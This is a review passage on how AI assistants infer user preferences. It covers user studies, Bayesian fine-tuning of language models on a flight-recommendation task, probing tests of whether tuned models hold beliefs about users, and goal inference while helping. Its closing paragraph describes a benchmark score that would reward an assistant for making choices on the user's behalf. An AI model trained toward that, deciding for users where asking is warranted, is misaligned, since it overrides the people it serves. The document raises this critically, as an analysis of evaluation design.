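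Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks. Compared with plain joystick control, it reduced the time they spent steering, but success rates and total times were similar. Completion time alone therefore doesn't show the effort it saved. Eleven of the 12 preferred it to the alternatives. Participants complained that one alternative kept interrupting them because it had predicted the wrong goal.

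*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Bayes' theorem, but to infer the movement a person intends. Participants use spoken commands and a joystick to make a robot rearrange a table to match a picture. The robot's usual behaviour supplies the prior over movements, and the joystick supplies the evidence. The system lowered participants' workload compared with steering alone. But it doesn't need to estimate why participants want the objects in those places, so its success is little evidence that a system can infer preferences.

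*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* includes robot-arm tests and a task in which people steer a cursor towards one of several targets. When the goal was very uncertain, its system improved completion time by 23 per cent over methods that infer the goal before deciding how much to help. This fits the theoretical case for using the whole posterior. However, the system also trains its inference and its help together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using the posterior.

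### Participants with their own preferences

An assigned goal makes an assistant's errors easy to measure, but it also makes the inference easier than it would be in ordinary life. A participant who can see the finished house doesn't have to decide what they like, and won't change their mind halfway through. Even studies of personal preferences sometimes assign them. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), which studies learning preferences over several sessions, gave participants a set of preferences about how the assistant should behave and had them make sure it followed these. Participants could add their own, but the assigned ones took priority.

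Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *Coloring Between the Lines*, let people keep their own preferences. On a website, 60 participants considered five imaginary meals served by a feeding robot. For each meal, the robot had to decide where to put the plate, which dip to use, how to tell when the person was ready for a bite, and whether to talk. Participants compared the choices of a system that learned about them with those of one that didn't, without being told which was which. They significantly preferred the learning system's choices at every meal after the first.

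This shows that a system can learn some real preferences quickly, but the system did not have to infer them from the participants' actions. After each comparison, participants reported their ideal dip, ready signal and amount of conversation, and said whether the robot would block their view. The later meals also reused the dips from the first two, so part of the system's success may have come from remembering answers. The system it was compared with learned nothing, so the comparison doesn't show whether this way of learning is better than another.

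Measuring success is harder when preferences are the participant's own. Silver and colleagues asked people which set of choices they preferred, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues could count correct blocks. A stated preference is a reasonable measure for dips, but less so when a bias affects both a person's choices and their answers. In the day trip, a person with the anchoring bias might reject a distant gallery and also sincerely report that the assistant was wrong to suggest it.

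The small samples matter most for unusual users. A study with 16 participants drawn at random has a 44 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 per cent of users. For a group of 1 per cent, the chance is 85 per cent. Fern and colleagues' players were all computer science graduate students, and Fu and colleagues' participants, recruited on a university campus, had an average age of 22. An assistant whose prior fits such people could do well in these studies and still fail the users whom the prior fits worst.

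Most of the tasks were also short. Fu and colleagues counted a task as failed after 90 seconds, and Song and colleagues stopped after seven minutes. People had little time to learn how the assistant interpreted their actions, or to become careless about checking its work. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants got more practice because they built the same house five times, but they worked with three different helpers and their goal never changed. The day trip would require people to pursue their own preferences through a long task while the assistant inferred those preferences mainly from their choices, and none of these experiments tested that.

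## Tests with language models

A language model can read a user's earlier choices and recommend a flight even if no one has specified a prior, a user model or a planning method. It might update on those choices roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, or it might make the same sensible guess for every user. To tell which, researchers need a task small enough that they can compute the correct posterior and compare the model's answers with it.

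### Five rounds of flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses such a task. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. A simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. For each feature, the user strongly or weakly prefers high or low values, or has no preference. That gives 5⁴ = 625 possible values of θ, or 624 excluding the user with no preference for any feature. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

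With 624 hypotheses, it is easy to enumerate them all. The researchers' exact assistant started from a uniform prior, ruled out every θ that didn't fit the user's choice, and recommended the flight with the highest average reward under the posterior. It picked the user's favourite 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

Seven of the eight untuned language models finished with accuracy between 37 and 51 per cent, and most hardly improved after the first round. The eighth, Llama 3 70B, reached 58 per cent. The researchers also had 720 people play the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. The participants' accuracy rose from 39 to 47 per cent, and some seemed to rely on a simple rule, such as always picking the cheapest flight.

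The exact assistant maximises average reward, but the score is how often it picks the user's favourite. Its result is therefore not quite the best that any system could achieve, although Qiu and colleagues describe it that way. In the earlier example with one slot left in the trip, the market had the highest average reward although neither type of user would have chosen it first. An assistant that recommended the flight most likely to be the favourite could score higher.

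The researchers also tried simple ways to improve one of the smaller models, Gemma 2 9B. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help, nor did giving it 30 rounds instead of five. They then asked it to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5 and used those ratings to calculate the best flight themselves. This gave 48 per cent accuracy, against 37 per cent for the model's own recommendations. When they described the exact posterior to the model in words, its recommendations were still only 38 per cent accurate. The model therefore had trouble both inferring preferences and applying them.

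### Teaching with guesses instead of answers

The researchers next fine-tuned three of the smaller models, which means they trained them further on examples of the desired behaviour. The examples were 6,240 sessions, ten for each possible user. One version of each model learned from sessions in which the assistant always recommended the user's favourite. Another learned from the exact assistant's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds. Qiu and colleagues call the second method *Bayesian teaching*.

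The table shows accuracy after five rounds for Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in that order. All the tuning used flights only.

| Task | Untuned | Tuned on correct answers | Tuned on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37%, 38%, 37% | 61%, 62%, 53% | 76%, 75%, 68% |
| Hotels | 37%, 41%, 36% | 53%, 56%, 48% | 66%, 65%, 59% |
| Web shopping | 54%, 59%, 43% | 61%, 63%, 66% | 73%, 70%, 69% |

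Training a model on the exact assistant's recommendations works better than training it on correct answers, even though the exact assistant is sometimes wrong. A likely reason is that the correct answer often depends on something the assistant can't yet know. Two users can make the same first choice and then want different flights, so training on correct answers pairs the same evidence with different recommendations. The exact assistant always gives the same recommendation after the same evidence.

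The kind of error also matters. When the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma's accuracy was only 45 per cent. The teacher's prior mattered less. Gemma's accuracy after Bayesian teaching was 71 per cent with a prior taken from its own stated beliefs and 66 per cent with a prior that reversed them.

The training sessions included all 624 users, so the flight results don't show that the models can infer a θ they weren't trained on. The hotel and web shopping tasks are better evidence of a general skill. Hotels have partly different features, such as distance from downtown. Web shopping uses real products and preferences such as "machine washable", and no exact assistant exists for it. Models trained directly on web shopping did better still, at 81 to 84 per cent, so Bayesian teaching is most useful where such data are hard to collect.

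### When the users are people

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. Each rated their own preferences and then chose a flight from each of five sets. Only 60 per cent of the choices matched the ratings, and both the exact assistant and the tuned models did worse than they had with simulated users. The models tuned on Bayesian guesses now did better than the exact assistant. The researchers attribute this to language models being more robust to noise.

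The exact assistant was easy to beat here because its user model allows no errors. A single careless choice can permanently rule out the user's true θ, as in the last row of the earlier table on β. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the same task, making one of the simulated user's choices random lowered the exact assistant's accuracy from 81 to 68 per cent, and making three random lowered it to 42 per cent. A fairer comparison would have given the exact assistant the softmax rule with a moderate β. The result is therefore evidence against assuming error-free users, but not against calculating the posterior explicitly.

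The untuned models did surprisingly well with real people from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Most participants wanted cheap flights, so a fixed guess often worked. Untuned Gemma hardly updated its initial assumptions about users, but those assumptions suited ordinary travellers. It scored about 60 per cent instead of 37 when the researchers looked only at simulated users with preferences that real participants had stated.

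This suggests using the language model for the prior and Bayes' theorem for the update, as *Agentic-Priors* does. It prompts the language model to estimate, for example, how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A formula converts the answers into the centre of a prior over θ, and a softmax user model then updates that prior after each choice. The paper tests the method on seven sets of survey and travel data, on choices such as trains, cars, beer and credit cards. Before any choices were observed, the language model's prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed one. Having the language model predict the next choice directly from the past ones was never significantly better than this method, and was up to 18 points worse.

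The language model was much worse at judging its own uncertainty. The researchers asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, but had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the assistant could learn properly. If the prior is bell-shaped, a range 16 times too narrow gives it 16² = 256 times too much weight relative to the user's choices. The researchers therefore set the width themselves.

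### Results from newer models

All eight untuned models in the flight comparison date from 2024 or 2025, so we can't infer from their scores how well the best models of late 2026 would do. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight task with three newer but small models. Without tuning, Gemma 4 4B, Qwen 3.5 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B scored between 40 and 42 per cent. Each user had up to 25 interactions instead of five, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the longer histories should have made the task easier.

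Hwang and colleagues had the models write hypotheses about the user as sentences, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revise them as the user made more choices. The models decided how to revise the hypotheses without using Bayes' theorem. Prompting the untuned models to do this raised accuracy to between 42 and 48 per cent.

Training helped far more. In *self-distillation*, the model first answers as usual and then answers again after seeing the user's next message, which contains feedback on its recommendation. Training moves the first answer towards the second. Accuracies were 62, 74 and 76 per cent with hypotheses included and 62, 74 and 74 per cent without them, so most of the improvement came from the training. A small model from 2026 can therefore learn the task but doesn't do it well without training. Hwang and colleagues didn't test any much larger models, so it is still unknown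 whether one would do well without training.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) did compare model sizes, though with older models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, a model read 50 film ratings by a user of one of four types and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but didn't reliably make better predictions from it. When estimating the bias of a coin from a series of flips, small models often changed their estimates too little, and large ones often changed them too much.

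### Whether the tuned model has beliefs about the user

A tuned model could pick the right flights without representing the user's preferences at all. It might instead have learned shortcuts that usually give the same answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this on Qiu and colleagues' tuned models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They set four requirements, each more demanding than the last:

1. The model recommends what the exact assistant would recommend.
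2. Its internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing text, encode the exact assistant's beliefs about θ.
3. Its recommendations depend on those encoded beliefs.
4. It turns the beliefs into a choice as the exact assistant does, by comparing average rewards.

To test the first requirement, they compared recommendations in the fifth round. The version tuned on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version tuned on correct answers. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' theorem requires. When the version tuned on Bayesian guesses disagreed with the exact assistant, it usually favoured that assistant's second choice.

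For the second, they trained *linear probes*, simple formulas fitted to predict the exact posterior from a model's activations. Up to about layer 15 of 42, the probes did no better than a uniform guess. In later layers, they recovered much of the posterior from both tuned versions and almost none from the untuned one. But a probe can find information that the model never uses.

The third test therefore changed the activations and measured the effect on the model's recommendations. For each feature, the researchers averaged the activations from 500 cases in which the exact assistant was especially sure that the user wanted, say, cheap flights. They then mixed this average into the model's activations during a new session. If the model acts on its beliefs, its recommendation should change in the same cases as the exact assistant's would after the same change of belief. The score gives equal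 weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't, so a model whose recommendations were unaffected by the inserted belief would score 0.5.

For the fourth, they used the exact assistant's formula to choose the flight based on the beliefs that the probes had found. If the formula does much better than the model, the model isn't making full use of its beliefs.

| Test | Tuned on Bayesian guesses | Tuned on correct answers |
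|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the exact assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Error in the decoded beliefs (uniform guess: about 0.66) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct response to an inserted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when the formula uses the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The formula improved on the first version by only 0.02, so that version already used its beliefs about as well as it could, and its remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs. The formula improved on the second version by 0.09, so that version encoded information about the user that it didn't fully use. Inserting beliefs from the first version raised the second version's response score from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below 0.77. Bayesian teaching seems to have improved both what the model encodes about the user and how it uses that information.

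Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the first version fully meets the first two requirements and partly meets the last two. The score of 0.77 is well short of 1, and they got it only by changing eight layers at 33 positions in the text. Changing a single layer at a single position had no effect. They also chose those layers and positions to suit the first version, which may explain some of the second version's low score.

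The model doesn't seem to update step by step, with each posterior becoming the next prior. When the researchers restricted the flow of information to force step-by-step updating, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When they instead forced the model to combine all the rounds at once, agreement fell only to 0.68. Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior either way, so not updating step by step doesn't by itself make the model less Bayesian.

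To decide whether to ask the user, an assistant also needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. The first version gave the flight it picked an average probability of 0.74, while the exact assistant gave its pick 0.46. The 0.46 comes from a softmax rule with β set to 1 and is well below the exact assistant's accuracy of 81 per cent, although Tsvilodub and colleagues call the language model more decisive because its probability was higher. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the first version was right 76 per cent of the time, so 0.74 is reasonable on average. The second version gave its picks a probability of 0.72 but was right only 61 per cent of the time, so it would probably ask too rarely.

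### Separate choices are not a plan

The flight task has five rounds, but it isn't sequential in the way the day trip is. Choosing a flight in one round doesn't affect the flights on offer in the next, so the value of a choice is just its immediate reward. The assistant never has to work out, as it might in the day trip, that a user skipped a favourite museum to leave time for two galleries. The good results therefore don't show that a tuned model could infer preferences from the steps of a plan.

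The user also reveals their favourite flight regardless of what the assistant recommends, so the model doesn't learn to discount choices influenced by its own advice. It also can't learn when to ask or wait, because the instructions tell it to use its best judgement and not to say it needs more information.

Bayesian teaching could in principle extend to plans, but the teacher would be harder to build. De Peuter and Kaski's advising assistant used about ten hours of processor time per day-trip session. At that rate, producing 6,240 sessions would take about 26 days on 100 processors. That is feasible, but their particle filter sometimes assigned high probability to the wrong preferences, and a model trained to imitate it might do the same.

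### Inferring a goal while helping

In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks in which each action is part of a plan. In the first, a person in a grid world carries one coloured block to another, and the assistant must work out which two blocks they want to join. In the second, a person does household jobs such as setting a table, and the assistant fetches things they will need.

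AssistanceZero learned to predict goals from simulations that recorded the right answer. MindZero needs only the person's actions. At each step, the model proposes several goals θᵢ with probabilities qᵢ, and training rewards it with

Σᵢ qᵢ · [log P(actions | θᵢ) + log P(θᵢ)] − Σᵢ qᵢ · log qᵢ

The first sum rewards goals that are plausible and would explain the actions. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities, which rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals. For a fixed list of different goals, the total is highest when each qᵢ is proportional to P(θᵢ) · P(actions | θᵢ), which is the posterior limited to that list. A planning program supplies the likelihoods in the grid world, and a language model supplies them in the household. After training, the model estimates the posterior without running either.

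The table shows how much faster the simulated person finished with help.

| Model that infers the goal | Joining blocks | Household jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, trained with MindZero | 23.0% | 19.1% |

In the block task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash kept changing their guesses, so the assistant kept changing direction and never picked up a block in time. These models had no training on the task, and the researchers switched off their extended reasoning so that they could respond in real time. Their scores of zero therefore reflect quick guesses rather than what the models could infer with more time.

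Helping too early can be worse than waiting, because an assistant that carries the wrong block loses time going back for the right one. In the household task, a version of MindZero that proposed only one goal at a time saved 10.3 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for the full version. A version without the entropy term saved only 5.2 per cent, because it converged on one goal too soon. The prior penalises absurd goals, such as wanting every item in the house, which would make almost any action look likely. It was less important in this task, and leaving it out lowered the saving to 17.0 per cent.

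Zhang and colleagues also had 12 people do four household jobs each. MindZero saved them 19.7 per cent of their time, Gemini 3 Flash 23.4 per cent and the untrained 4B model 2.6 per cent. The difference between MindZero and Gemini was not statistically significant, but with only 12 people and standard errors above 6 points, the study couldn't have detected a modest difference. The jobs came from the researchers' test set, so the assistant had to infer assigned goals rather than the participants' own preferences.

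### Learning when to speak

MindZero's assistant fetches objects without saying anything, but an assistant on a phone has to decide whether a suggestion is worth an interruption, and people differ in how much interruption they welcome. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained a small language model to make this decision. They created 1,000 simulated people based on US census statistics, gave each a week of activities, and recorded how they reacted to an assistant's proposals. This produced about 100,000 examples, each labelled with the kinds of preference involved, such as timing, tone or how much the assistant may do without permission.

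After this general training, the assistant adapts to one person through *activation steering*. The method averages the assistant's activations for behaviour that the person rejected and for behaviour that they asked for, then adds the difference between the two averages to its activations from then on. Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted beliefs in a similar way, but they did so to test what a model encodes rather than to personalise it.

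The researchers scored timing by how often the assistant's decision to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated person wanted. The untuned model scored 0.140, a model trained only to imitate good responses scored 0.393, and the model trained with the preference labels scored 0.817. Adapting the last model to individuals raised its score to nearly 0.9.

The rise from 0.140 to 0.817 is less impressive than it looks. The assistant has only two options at each moment, so always doing the opposite of the untuned model would score 0.86, unless the untuned model often failed to give a usable decision. If people wanted silence 86 per cent of the time, for example, a model that always interrupted would score 0.140 and one that never spoke would score 0.86. A better test would include for comparison an assistant that always stays silent. The simulated people's overall ratings of the assistant's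 interventions rose less, from 0.797 to 0.915 on a scale from 0 to 1.

GPT-4.1 wrote the activity schedules for the training data and played the simulated people in the tests. The tests therefore have the same weakness as De Peuter and Kaski's, in which the user and the assistant relied on the same model. Xuan and colleagues treat the simulations as a check on how the method behaves, not as an estimate of its benefit to real users. In a separate study, 34 people more often preferred the personalised responses and reported more trust and comfort as the assistant adapted. But they judged illustrated scenarios, so a badly timed suggestion didn't interrupt anything they were doing.

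Automatic scores can also discourage an assistant from leaving decisions to the user. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) describes a conversation in which GPT-6 Luna helps a simulated traveller find the cheapest suitable flight and hotel for a trip from New York to Florence. The model named a suitable flight and hotel but left the final choice to the traveller. It scored nothing for this, because the scoring counts only options that the assistant records as chosen. Training on that score would teach an assistant to decide for the user even when asking would be valuable.
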